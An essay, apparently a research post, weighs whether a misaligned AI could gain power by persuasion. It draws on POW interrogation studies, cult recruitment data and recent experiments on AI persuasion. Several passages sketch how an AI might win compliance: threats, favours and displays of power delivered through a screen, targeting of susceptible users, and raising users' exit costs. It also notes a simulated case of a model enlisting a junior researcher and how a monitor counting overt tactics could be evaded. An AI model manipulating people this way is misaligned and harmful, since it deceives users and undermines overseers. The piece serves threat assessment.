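Hinkle and Wolff, who were consultants to the US Department of Defense, traced Soviet and Chinese interrogation methods to police practice from before the Russian Revolution. The Okhrana, the tsar's secret police, had held suspects indefinitely in hunger and filth and questioned them repeatedly. The Soviet police organised this better and had interrogators argue from Communist ideology, and the Chinese added the group cell. The interrogators had no formal training in psychology. *Coercive Persuasion* reports no evidence that either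 the Soviets or the Chinese made systematic use of the work of Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who conditioned dogs, although popular accounts credited them with techniques based on it.

The US Air Force studied its own men and reached the same conclusion. Of the 235 airmen the Chinese returned after the armistice, about half had faced attempts to extort false confessions. Albert Biderman, in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957), writes that "essentially there was nothing new or spectacular" about what had happened to them. He groups the captors' methods into eight types: isolation, control of what the prisoner could perceive, exhaustion, threats, occasional favours, displays of total power and knowledge, degradation, and the enforcement of trivial rules.

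Biderman left torture off the list because inflicting pain was neither necessary nor particularly effective. Attempts in which the captors used violence were especially likely to fail completely. The captors did torture many airmen in one way, by making them stand or sit at attention for very long periods. One man had to do so day and night for a week, with only brief rests. Biderman explains that such a prisoner seems to be fighting himself, because he is the one keeping himself on his feet. The prisoner also assumes that the interrogator will do something worse if he sits down, although interrogators were often not allowed to do more than slap or kick him.

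Biderman found that the Chinese interrogators were clumsy at first and that their success tripled with experience. This is less reassuring than his other findings, because it shows that interrogators who use ordinary methods can still improve with practice. An AI that talks to millions of people would get far more practice than they did.

The CIA searched for its own brainwashing technique. Under a programme called MKUltra, which began in 1953, it funded experiments with LSD, hypnosis and other means of controlling behaviour, some of them on people who did not know they were taking part. Introvigne suggests that the agency had come to believe some of its own propaganda and was trying to copy the supposed Communist method, and he describes the results as inconclusive. The CIA's director ordered the destruction of most of the files in 1973, so nobody can check in detail what the experiments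 found. The surviving record contains no dependable technique, although the agency had money, secrecy and few scruples. *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint*, a CIA document from the agency's files, objects to "uncritical use of the term" and calls it "anxiety producing".

### How many complied and how many converted

According to Hinkle and Wolff, interrogators in North Korea pressed 78 officers to make false confessions, and 38 did so. The pressure included mock firing squads, beatings, and confinement in water-soaked holes in the ground. The amount of physical pressure was not directly related to whether a man confessed. Some men held out through months of brutality, while others confessed after little more than a threat. Air Force researchers found that rank, education, religion and length of service made no difference either.

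Dividing the men into those who confessed and those who did not also obscures how much their responses varied. Biderman lists about two dozen possible responses between complete resistance and complete compliance. A man might write a confession but refuse to sign it, fill it with obvious contradictions, or confess one day and retract the next. Biderman says one could truthfully claim that all the men resisted or that all of them complied, depending on where one drew the line. Very few went through the full treatment, and none of those became the sincerely repentant criminal the Chinese wanted.

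The figures for captured soldiers, a much larger group, also depend on definitions. Army researchers classed roughly 15 per cent of the returned men as collaborators and 5 per cent as active resisters. The other 80 per cent or so had done neither to any marked degree. But Schein, in a passage quoted by the blog Global Dashboard, says that only a few men avoided collaboration altogether, and that most of the men at some time did things that "seemed to them trivial" but that the Chinese could use. The two accounts are compatible if the Army counted only serious collaboration. Schein's lower threshold may be more useful here, because an AI might need only an act that seems trivial to the person who performs it.

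Conversion was much rarer. About 7,100 Americans became prisoners in Korea. Some 2,700 died in captivity, about 4,400 came home, and 21 refused to go. That is about one in 210 survivors, which probably still overstates the number of believers. Hinkle and Wolff found that few of the 21 had any real interest in Communism. Most had a reputation as informers, feared prosecution at home, and had heard rosy promises of education and a better living in China. Some were disappointed there and returned to the United States.

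Lifton got news of 21 of his 25 Western subjects three or four years after their release, and visited several of them. Only one, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, was a lasting convert. Most of the others were more hostile to Communism than before their arrest. Hinkle and Wolff report that converts' new attitudes usually faded within a few weeks of leaving the Communist environment, though a small proportion seemed to change for good.

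Some effects of thought reform outlasted the beliefs. Father Vechten, a Dutch missionary, hated Communism more after his imprisonment than before, but thought reform had also made him more prone to guilt. He dreamed of being back in prison and could not forgive himself for the concessions he had made there. He thought other people should be harder on themselves too. When a colleague blamed his racket for a bad shot at table tennis, Vechten told him, half joking, that a Chinese prison would teach him what was really his own fault.

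The Chinese had more success with their own citizens. Lifton divides Chinese intellectuals into zealous converts, resisters, and adapters. He considers the adapters, who were partly convinced and mainly wanted a place in the new society, the most common. But he thinks a large number of those aged 15 to 22, perhaps a majority, were zealous converts. It is uncertain how deep these conversions went. Lifton (1968) later recalled that the Chinese he met had passed through a series of beliefs, each of which they could "readily abandon".

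### How far to trust the record

Almost all of these numbers are small. If one prisoner in ten had truly converted, there would still be more than a one-in-three chance that a random sample of 21 contained one convert or none. The samples were also not random. The 15 people interviewed for *Coercive Persuasion* were chosen because they had experienced the full force of thought reform, so their accounts can help explain conversion but can't show how common it was. Lifton's Chinese subjects had left China, often because they disliked thought reform. None of them was a clear example of a zealous convert, so he based his estimate for the young on what these subjects and others had seen around them.

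Returning prisoners also had reasons to distort their accounts. A man who had signed a false confession faced disgrace and possibly a court martial, so it helped him to say that he had been forced and had never believed any of it. Because Lifton had met his Westerners so soon after their release, he could compare their later stories with the earlier ones. Two of the men had adjusted the past to suit what they now believed. The man he calls Bishop Barker remembered outwitting his captors at every turn and conceding nothing, which Lifton knew to be untrue. Father Simon, by contrast, now denied that his captors had been brutal.

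Another difficulty is that the prisoners did not return to a neutral environment. Lifton's colleagues asked him whether the West would put them through a second "brainwashing", which was a fair question in Vechten's case. Vechten went first to Rome, where he made a full religious confession and felt his old way of judging return. His new attitudes faded after the pressure stopped, but also after a community he loved had begun to press him in the opposite direction, and the studies cannot separate these two causes. The difference matters for AI because a user who stays in touch with the system does not leave its influence as completely as the released prisoners left their captors.

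Cold War politics influenced who paid for the research. Lifton acknowledges support from the Asia Foundation, which was secretly receiving CIA money at the time, and from the US Surgeon General's Office. Harold Wolff became president of the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, a front through which the CIA funded MKUltra research, and the preface to *Coercive Persuasion* thanks an officer of the same society for his knowledge of psychological warfare. The conclusion that the Communists had no secret weapon is more credible because it contradicted the propaganda of the researchers' own side. Biderman's judgement that resistance was the "dominant ingredient" in almost every airman's behaviour deserves more caution, since he worked for the Air Force.

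### When compliance is enough

Captors who controlled a man's food, sleep and company for years could seldom make him believe, so it is reasonable to infer that a chatbot would be even less likely to convert people, at least adults who can return to their old surroundings. But a misaligned AI may need only a signature like the police commissioner's, which transferred authority whatever he believed, or a password, or an engineer's silence about a strange log entry. The captors obtained things of this kind from a great many people.

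Biderman thinks the Chinese could also have obtained usable false confessions much sooner by saying plainly what they wanted, as some North Korean interrogators did. He separates making a prisoner compliant from teaching him what to do once he was. The teaching was slow, and with one airman the whole effort lasted two years, partly because the Chinese wanted a complete performance of guilt and seldom told the prisoner what it should contain. An AI that wants a signature can avoid this delay by saying which document to sign.

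The fourth premise is that the change must last until nobody can reverse the transfer of power, and compliance is weak on this point. The airmen's obedience mostly ended with their captivity, and they then told military interviewers what had happened to them. A person who has complied without converting may likewise become a witness, often an angry one. That matters a great deal if he has signed an order his superiors can still cancel, but hardly at all if he has given up a password that the system needs for only a minute. An AI that relied on compliance would therefore have to obtain something irreversible at once or keep up the pressure.

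The Chinese state kept up the pressure on its own intellectuals, whose case shows that obedience can last without belief. In early 1956 Chou En-lai cited a survey of 141 teachers in which the share of "progressive" ones had risen from 18 to 41 per cent in six years. The next year, in the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao Tse-tung pressed intellectuals to criticise the Party openly, and the bitterness of their criticism surprised its leaders. A Peking professor called the term thought reform "rather repulsive", and a science lecturer warned that the masses might overthrow the Communists. The Party struck back, and the critics recanted almost immediately. Lifton concludes that each new round of reform tended to make people more resentful and their conversions less believable. The government could still rule people it had failed to convince, because they could not leave for a place outside its control,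 such as Hong Kong.

An AI would have to apply pressure without a prison. Two of Biderman's eight methods, exhaustion and degradation, require control of a person's body in the forms he describes, and a third, control over what a prisoner perceives, mostly does too. Leaving isolation aside, an AI could use the other four through a screen: threats, occasional favours, displays of power and knowledge, and insistence on petty rules. Captors used the displays to suggest that resistance was futile, much as the AI in the memetic cocoon scenario tells its most sophisticated readers that it will win anyway.

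No study of these prisoners tested those four methods on their own. The officers who confessed were also cold, hungry, short of sleep and unable to leave. The confession rate of 38 in 78 may therefore not apply to an official who is fed and rested and can telephone a colleague before he signs.

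## Cult recruitment: few join and most leave

Unlike a prisoner of war, a person who meets a cult recruiter can usually eat, sleep, phone a friend and go home. Someone talking to a chatbot is in much the same position. Some of the best evidence about people who meet cult recruiters comes from the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954. His followers, whom the public called Moonies, believed he was the Messiah. They spent long hours selling flowers and seeking converts, and most accepted the marriage partners he chose for them.

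In *The Unification Church*, Barker (2018) describes the Western converts of the 1970s as disproportionately young, white, middle-class and well educated. Their parents could not see why anyone would give up a promising career to join the church, and many concluded that it had brainwashed their children by methods nobody could resist. Some paid large sums to "deprogrammers", who kidnapped converts and held them until they renounced the faith.

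### From a first visit to lasting membership

Most people who attended the church's workshops resisted its methods. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Eileen Barker (2011), a sociologist at the London School of Economics, recalls tracking more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. Sexton (1984), in *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, reports that 10 per cent of the guests joined for more than a week and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later.

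Most people who visited a Moonie centre never went to a workshop. Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie* quotes an estimate that fewer than one in 200 visitors were still in the movement two years later. If 40 of every 1,000 workshop guests stayed that long, there must have been more than 8,000 visitors for every 1,000 workshop guests.

| Stage | People | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
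| Visited a centre at least once | more than 8,000 | |
| Attended a workshop | 1,000 | fewer than 1 in 8 |
| Joined for more than a week | 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Full-time members two years later | 40 | 2 in 5 |

The top row is rough because it assumes that everyone who stayed had attended a workshop, and its source article gives somewhat different percentages for the workshops themselves. The table also leaves out everyone who took a leaflet in the street and walked on.

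Marc Galanter, an American psychiatrist, followed 104 potential converts in the United States at about the same time, and Barker calls his results remarkably similar to hers. Only about ten of the 104 stayed, so his study is better evidence of how many guests the church lost than of what kind of person stayed. Later research found that people who did join also tended to leave quickly. The sociologist James Beckford estimated that about three-quarters of British recruits left within a year, and called this a revolving door. The psychiatrist Saul Levine reported in *Radical Departures* (1984) that more than nine in ten of the young people he studied went home within two years of joining a radical group.

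Because of this turnover, the church stayed small while recruiting constantly. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, estimates that it never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West, although 30,000 or more may have passed through it during the 1970s. If a group recruits at a steady rate, its size settles at the number of recruits per year times the average stay in years. With 3,000 recruits a year and an average stay of one year, it has 3,000 members. Persuading people to stay for two years on average would double its size without any increase in recruitment.

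Outsiders overestimated the church's size because they saw its recruiters in so many places. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, the head of an anti-cult organisation protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, since he was counting everyone who had ever joined, while she was counting only current members. Students in British Columbia once told her that the province had hundreds of members, but after two days of searching she found that there were four.

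These rates do not hold everywhere. *Geopolitical Mission Strategy*, a study of the church in Japan, puts its membership there at more than fifty thousand and reports that courts have found its recruitment methods illegal. A forecast based only on the London workshops would have greatly underestimated the church's membership in Japan.

### Who joined

The best-known account of conversion also came from the Unification Church, which John Lofland and Rodney Stark observed on the American West Coast when it was still tiny. *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) proposed seven conditions for conversion. The convert feels lasting and acute tension in his life, is used to solving problems in religious terms, and thinks of himself as a seeker. He meets the group at a turning point, such as the end of his studies or the loss of a job. He has or forms a friendship with a member. His ties to people outside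 are weak, or the group neutralises them. Finally, he spends a great deal of time with members, which turns him from someone who only professes the belief into someone the group can put to work.

Lofland and Stark called this a "value-added" model because each condition counts only in combination with the ones before it. The model is plausible, but they collected too little information about people who spent time with the group and never joined. Many of those people may also have been tense, religious and between jobs. Barker complains that such explanations are often so broad that a reader might wonder why every young adult isn't a member.

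*The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) tests that model on American converts to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement. The evidence best supported two of the model's conditions, friendship with members and intensive contact with them, while several others did not seem necessary. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) compares ten case studies and discusses Snow and Phillips's conclusion that the model does not apply generally. According to Breschel, Lofland later said he had intended it only as an example of how to build a model for one particular movement.

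Barker used comparison groups and found only small differences. Moonies were no less educated than other people, and their mental health was not measurably worse. Many came from happy families. They were more likely to have had a dip in happiness and self-confidence somewhat later than most people do. When she asked what their ideals had been when they met the church, the answer that best separated Moonies from everyone else was "'Something' but did not know what". British Moonies resembled other British people of their age more than they resembled Moonies in America or continental Europe.

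Critics of cults also found no single type of recruit. In *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*, Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986) suggest that naive idealism, a recent romantic disappointment or trouble at college may be factors, but note that well-adjusted high achievers joined too. They cite a survey of San Francisco-area students in which half were open to an invitation to a cult meeting but only about 3 per cent said they belonged to such a group. Even a recruiter who knew a good deal about each student would therefore have found it hard to predict who would join.

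### Finding converts or making them

A group can gain committed members by selection (finding people already inclined to join) or by treatment (changing people who were not). If cults rely mostly on selection, a persuasive AI could gather sympathisers but would have little power over anyone else.

The failure rate doesn't show whether a workshop converts people or only finds those who were already inclined to join. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 guests stay and 960 go home. The 40 may already have been looking for a strict religious community and would have found another within the year, in which case the workshop changed nobody. Alternatively, 50 of the guests may have been at a low point in their lives, and the workshop converted 40 of them, none of whom would otherwise have joined anything. In the second case, the method worked on four out of five of the people it was suited to, much as a drug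 for a rare disease may cure most patients who have the disease and do nothing for anyone else.

The high failure rate does rule out a method that works on almost anybody. To separate the other two possibilities, a researcher would have to admit some applicants to the workshop at random, turn the rest away, and compare the two groups years later. The church had no reason to allow this. The guests had also volunteered, so the rate for a random sample of Londoners would presumably have been far below 4 per cent.

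Some of what happened at the workshops looks like treatment. Hosts surrounded guests with affection, never left them alone, gave them no time to reflect, and withheld important facts about the church. In San Francisco they gave Barker a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (Galanti, 1984) describes a three-day workshop in northern California that Galanti, an anthropologist, attended under an assumed identity. She had expected brainwashing and did not find it, but was struck by how subtly and powerfully the members influenced her.

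Hosts also lied. Eighteen per cent of American Moonies told Barker that they had not realised which church they were joining until they were in it, and Galanter estimated that deception brought in about half of the new members in the early 1970s. Hiding the organisation's name is manipulation, since the guest is mistaken about what he is agreeing to. It probably helped the church more with recruiting members than with keeping them, because a full-time member was bound to find out whom he worked for. Barker concluded that joining was considerably nearer to rational choice than to irresistible brainwashing. Her figures are better evidence that recruitment could be resisted than that joining was a rational choice.

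### The brainwashing dispute

Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist, argued that cults practise thought reform without needing prisons. In *The process of brainwashing*, she writes that the key is to keep people unaware that anyone is manipulating them or moving them towards ends that will harm them. She held that the usual result is "almost limitless control" for varying periods of time. The sociologist Janja Lalich focuses more on life inside the group. Her *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups* (2025) lists patterns such as pressure to cut ties with family, leaders who decide whom members may marry, and loyal members who cannot imagine a life outside and fear reprisals if they consider leaving. She warns that the list cannot diagnose a cult, and that the effects of such groups range from fairly benign to dangerous.

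Most sociologists of religion rejected the idea of brainwashing. Richardson (1993), in *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions*, argues that if brainwashing were as powerful as claimed, the groups said to use it would have grown large and kept their members, but the Unification Church in the United States had shrunk to 2,000 or 3,000 members. He adds that converts often sought these groups out, that studies found many of them less distressed after joining, and that Lifton had rejected the use of his work on China in legal attacks on cults. Introvigne objects that the theory is circular, because its supporters identify cults by their use of brainwashing, then infer the brainwashing from beliefs they think nobody in their right mind would hold.

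The two sides also relied on different sources. Singer's supporters learned much of what they knew from former members, and deprogrammers had taught many of them to see themselves as victims. Barker notes that people who left on their own, without deprogramming, were considerably less hostile to their old groups. But parents may have been more likely to hire a deprogrammer when a son or daughter was in serious trouble, so deprogramming may not explain all of the difference. Current members are no more reliable, because a sample of them excludes everyone who was unhappy enough to leave.

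In the 1980s a board of the American Psychological Association set up a task force under Singer, usually known as DIMPAC, to report on deceptive and indirect persuasion. In its draft report, the task force estimated that at least ten million Americans had been involved with cultic groups, if only briefly, over about fifteen years. It also conceded that there were no reliable data for comparing the harm done in cults with the harm done in ordinary society. On 11 May 1987 the board rejected the report because it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed critical approach. The board also said in its memorandum that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue itself, though opponents of the brainwashing theory have often cited the rejection as a verdict against the theory.

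The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki then moved the argument from joining to leaving. His *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) treats brainwashing as one of several things that can raise the cost of leaving a religious community. A group may recruit by ordinary means and brainwash people who have already converted. The effect would be a rise in exit costs, which can in principle be measured. If a member would leave for $10,000 one year but only for $100,000 the next, her exit cost has risen, whatever she says about being free to leave. Zablocki also predicted that a group would brainwash members only if this cost less than the surveillance otherwise needed to stop them from running away.

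Dick Anthony, a psychologist who had helped to discredit Singer's theory, answered Zablocki with a 103-page critique. His central charge was that Zablocki had assumed, without saying so, that members lose their free will, which no observation could confirm or refute. Zablocki (2005) divided the critique into 98 propositions and found no relevant and correct criticism among them. That result deserves some scepticism, since Zablocki was judging his own critic. But he has the stronger argument on the central charge, because claiming that members have more to lose by leaving does not imply that they can no longer choose.

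Richardson's strongest points are about recruitment, so they weaken Singer's theory much more than Zablocki's. High turnover is still a problem for Zablocki, because a group that reliably raised exit costs should lose fewer people. He can reply that most recruits leave before the process has gone far, and that its effects appear only in those who stay. That may be true, but those who stay could also be the ones who liked the life from the start. To test his theory, researchers would have to measure the same people's exit costs repeatedly, starting soon after they joined, and include those who left. Zablocki says his 2005 paper defends the form of the theory and does not try to show how common brainwashing is.

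Leaving a group can be hard even without any special process to keep people in. Newcombe, in *Lessons from cults and sectarian groups*, points out that admitting a mistake about a major life decision is humiliating, and that this alone can keep people in a group they have serious doubts about. Leaving is easier for someone with a friend or relative willing to take them in, which people born into a group may not have. Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016) reports interviews showing that second-generation members found it harder to leave than their parents' generation did, and that many delayed because leaving meant breaking with their families. In the Unification Church, such difficulties delayed departures but did not prevent them. According to Barker, a large majority of the first generation born into it have left.

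Kent and Lindquist (2019), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, explain why the argument never ended. Some writers use "brainwashing" to mean a programme of isolation, forced confession and intense study that an organisation runs, while others use it to mean a psychological condition in the victim, so each side can refute something its opponents did not mean. Scholars on both sides have also testified as expert witnesses in lawsuits, and some of the groups have sponsored conferences and paid academics as consultants. Kent himself has taken part in the dispute, on the side more critical of the groups. Barker first met the Moonies at a conference they had invited her to, but she insisted on independent funding before she would study them.

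By 2026, American courts and most academic specialists in new religions had long rejected brainwashing as an explanation, but the idea was returning through a different area of law. Religion Watch's *Brainwashing's second act still targeting religion* (2026) summarises an article in which Introvigne and Marco Respinti argue that prosecutors now apply it under human trafficking laws. In Argentina, they write, prosecutors have treated volunteer work in religious communities as forced labour obtained by psychological coercion, and have taken members' denials as proof of manipulation. Courts there have thrown out some of these cases, and others are pending. Introvigne and Respinti campaign on this question, so this is one side's account. But if a denial counts as proof, no answer from a member could clear the group, and anyone trying to tell whether an AI has manipulated a contented user will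 face the same problem.

### What the averages hide

In November 1978, US Congressman Leo Ryan visited Jonestown, a settlement in the Guyanese jungle where followers of the American preacher Jim Jones lived. Gunmen shot him and four companions dead at the airstrip as he was leaving. A few hours later, Jones and more than 900 of his followers were dead, most from cyanide. The community had rehearsed the poisoning several times. Barker writes that they killed the babies first, squirting the poison down their throats with syringes, then gave it to the older children, and that the adults lined up to drink it last.

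It is uncertain how much persuasion contributed to the deaths at Jonestown. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and the youngest could not have consented. Several people were shot as they tried to escape into the jungle, which suggests that others drank the poison because they saw no way out. By then Jonestown was more like a prison than a weekend workshop. Still, many of the adults had chosen to follow Jones to Guyana, and enough remained loyal on the last day to carry out the killing.

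Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group led by Shoko Asahara, turned its violence on outsiders. In March 1995 five members, one of them a heart surgeon, released the nerve gas sarin on trains in the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Most of Aum's roughly 10,000 members in Japan knew nothing of the plan. The Unification Church has far more members there, so membership figures would have been a poor guide to which group was more dangerous.

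High turnover may make the remaining core more extreme. Imagine a group of 1,000 in which 50 people would obey any order. If nine-tenths of the others leave and all 50 stay, the group falls to 145 members, and the share who would obey any order rises from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent without anyone changing their mind. The people most likely to object have left, so a newcomer sees little disagreement. An observer who knew only that the group had lost 85 per cent of its members would probably conclude that it was finished.

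People who worried about cults were also watching the wrong groups. Before the deaths at Jonestown, anti-cult organisations had not mentioned Jones's church, the People's Temple, in their literature. Two months after the deaths, a pollster asked residents of Washington, DC about a list of religious groups, including one he had made up. One in ten claimed to have heard of the invented group, and over a quarter disapproved of it.

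### When recruitment costs almost nothing

The Moonies in London filled 25 guest places at two-day workshops for every member they still had two years later. Each guest needed constant company, and recruits had to be fed and housed. The time and money this takes limit how many people a human group can recruit, whether its success rate is 4 per cent or one in 200. An AI that already talks to hundreds of millions of people could have the equivalent of 25 weekends of conversation with each of them at very little cost, and a success rate that kept the Moonies tiny would give it a very large following.

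But we can't just multiply the rate by the number of users. The people Barker studied had chosen to visit a religious centre, whereas most people open a chatbot for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet or asking about a rash. An AI also comes without a human group. When researchers tested Lofland and Stark's model, the conditions that held up best were friendship and intensive contact with members. An AI would have to get other users to provide these, as in the movements around chatbots discussed later.

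Selecting recruits is the part of the process that an AI could do better than a cult. The Moonies approached strangers in the street and could not tell who was at a turning point. Chatbot users often mention that they have just left a partner or lost a job, and the model that Williams and colleagues trained in simulation learned to single out susceptible users from much weaker clues. If cults succeed mainly by finding the right few people, better selection matters more than any gain in eloquence.

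High turnover would also hurt an AI less than it hurt the Moonies, at least for some purposes. A system that persuaded a million people a day, each for only a week, would have seven million supporters at any time. That could be enough to flood a legislature with letters. But those supporters wouldn't help if the system needed one particular official to keep deferring to it for two years.

Zablocki's exit costs, or what a person loses by leaving, are initially very low for a chatbot user. A Moonie had given up a career to live with fellow believers and had perhaps married one of them, so leaving meant losing that life and admitting to his parents that they had been right. Someone who talks to an AI in the evenings and has told nobody can stop without explaining himself. An AI would have to build up exit costs in some other way. Zablocki's prediction about when a group would bother with the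 programme doesn't make clear whether an AI would. The programme would take an AI little effort to run, but so would watching its users, since everything they say to it is already on record.

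## What conversation with an AI does to beliefs and actions

Experiments with ten-minute AI chats are good evidence of what talk achieves by itself, because participants are neither held captive like prisoners nor surrounded by cult members. In the usual design, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rate the statement again. A control group talks with a model about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in points on the scale.

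### Why AI conversations persuade

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* summarises the largest study of this kind, led by Kobi Hackenburg and published in *Science* in 2025. More than 76,000 people talked with 19 models about 707 political positions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that participants' views shifted by about 10 points on average, and that conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than single written messages, depending on the model.

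The researchers compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values. Telling the model to emphasise facts and evidence worked best, making it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Tailoring the conversation to the participant, which many people had feared most, consistently added less than one point. But this tailoring used people's attitudes and demographic details. An assistant that has discussed a user's divorce with him for six months has far more information about him, and the study did not test how much that would add.

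Additional training increased persuasiveness more than model size did. A small open model trained on examples of successful persuasion matched or beat much larger ones. A developer could make a model much more persuasive without building a bigger one, and might do so by accident by rewarding replies that win users over. The same methods made the models less accurate. AISI suggests that a model made to give more and more facts may run out of reliable ones, and points out that this would not mean false claims are more persuasive than true ones.

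### Practised human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations with AI models or human persuaders. In the first experiment, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders had prepared, and the best could win £1,000. The debaters chose the policy issues on which everyone competed.

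| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week with the issues, after about 10,000 conversations in a typical career | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 |
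| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI models | | About 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they made 50% more checkable claims, but they became only slightly more persuasive, and that improvement could have been chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect as large as the AI's.

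When the researchers held the AI to roughly the length and speed of the coached debaters' messages, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as they did. The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each, whereas the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, how far people moved correlated closely with the number of claims, and more closely than with the number of accurate claims. The researchers cannot say why. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include one that suits the listener, or people may take quantity itself as a sign of a strong case.

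This makes the AI's lead less alarming for some purposes than it looks in the table. Given an afternoon, a human aide can also write 300 words full of facts, so an advantage that comes from typing speed may not carry over to written briefings. It would matter more where an official consults the system live, or where nobody could afford an aide for each person.

People may also resist an AI less than they resist a person. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts*, Geoff Tomaino (2026) had participants discuss questions such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. He told some that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to a person, although a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. People in pilot studies had described an AI's opinions as fixed,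 so participants may have seen little point in arguing with one. If so, telling users that they are talking to a machine could lower their resistance, at least on questions they care little about.

Most of the effect was temporary. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Any effect lasting that long after a 15-minute conversation is remarkable, but the argument for takeover by influence requires far more lasting change. An AI that had only one conversation with someone would therefore usually need that person to make the decision it wanted soon afterwards.

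### From opinions to actions

The same researchers also tested whether an AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI by about 21p. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, that people deciding about fractions of a pound may not behave as they would with larger sums. The canvassers also had to work by text, so participants couldn't see their faces. About four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

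*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which models urged 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

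The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed people's opinions and how many signatures it collected. Of eight strategies in the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. A strategy that combined all the others got the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

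This matters if a misaligned AI needs people to act but doesn't need to change their beliefs. It could look for people who already lean towards its view and ask them to act on it, much as Claude Opus 4.5 turned to a worried junior researcher in the simulated office. The petition results suggest this could work for small favours. They are weaker evidence about requests with more at stake, since nobody risked a job or a friendship by signing.

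How much influence an AI has also depends on the subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes efficacy (how well a system's influence works when tried) from propensity (how often the system tries it). In this study, Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal, others talked with one that had also been given manipulative tactics to use, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and a third group read one-sided cards.

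The tasks covered three fields. In finance, participants split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small real bonus on their choice. In public policy, they could sign a petition or give up part of their bonus. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements. Compared with the cards, the AI had the most influence in finance, less in policy and the least in health. One reason may be that the health cards, which participants took for reviews by other users, were unusually persuasive. People also found the model more repetitive and less helpful about health. The ranking may therefore reflect the study's design as much as people's susceptibility. Results in India differed from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so tests on British and American volunteers may not predict what happens elsewhere.

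Telling the model to use manipulative tactics mostly made little difference to its effect on participants. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one such tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was given only the hidden goal. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, although the model may have used them with people who were already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers must measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it influences people. A monitor that counted only guilt trips and threats could miss a model that influenced people just as much without them.

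### False claims and their correction

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans each discussed with an AI model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version promoted the theories just as readily and almost as effectively. True conclusions did have one advantage, since very large changes of mind were more common among people the model argued out of a theory than among those it argued into one.

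The new beliefs were easy to undo. Right afterwards, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the researchers had a record of every claim and corrected the false ones within minutes. A misaligned system would not arrange for its claims to be corrected, and a friend who wanted to help would first have to find out what it had said.

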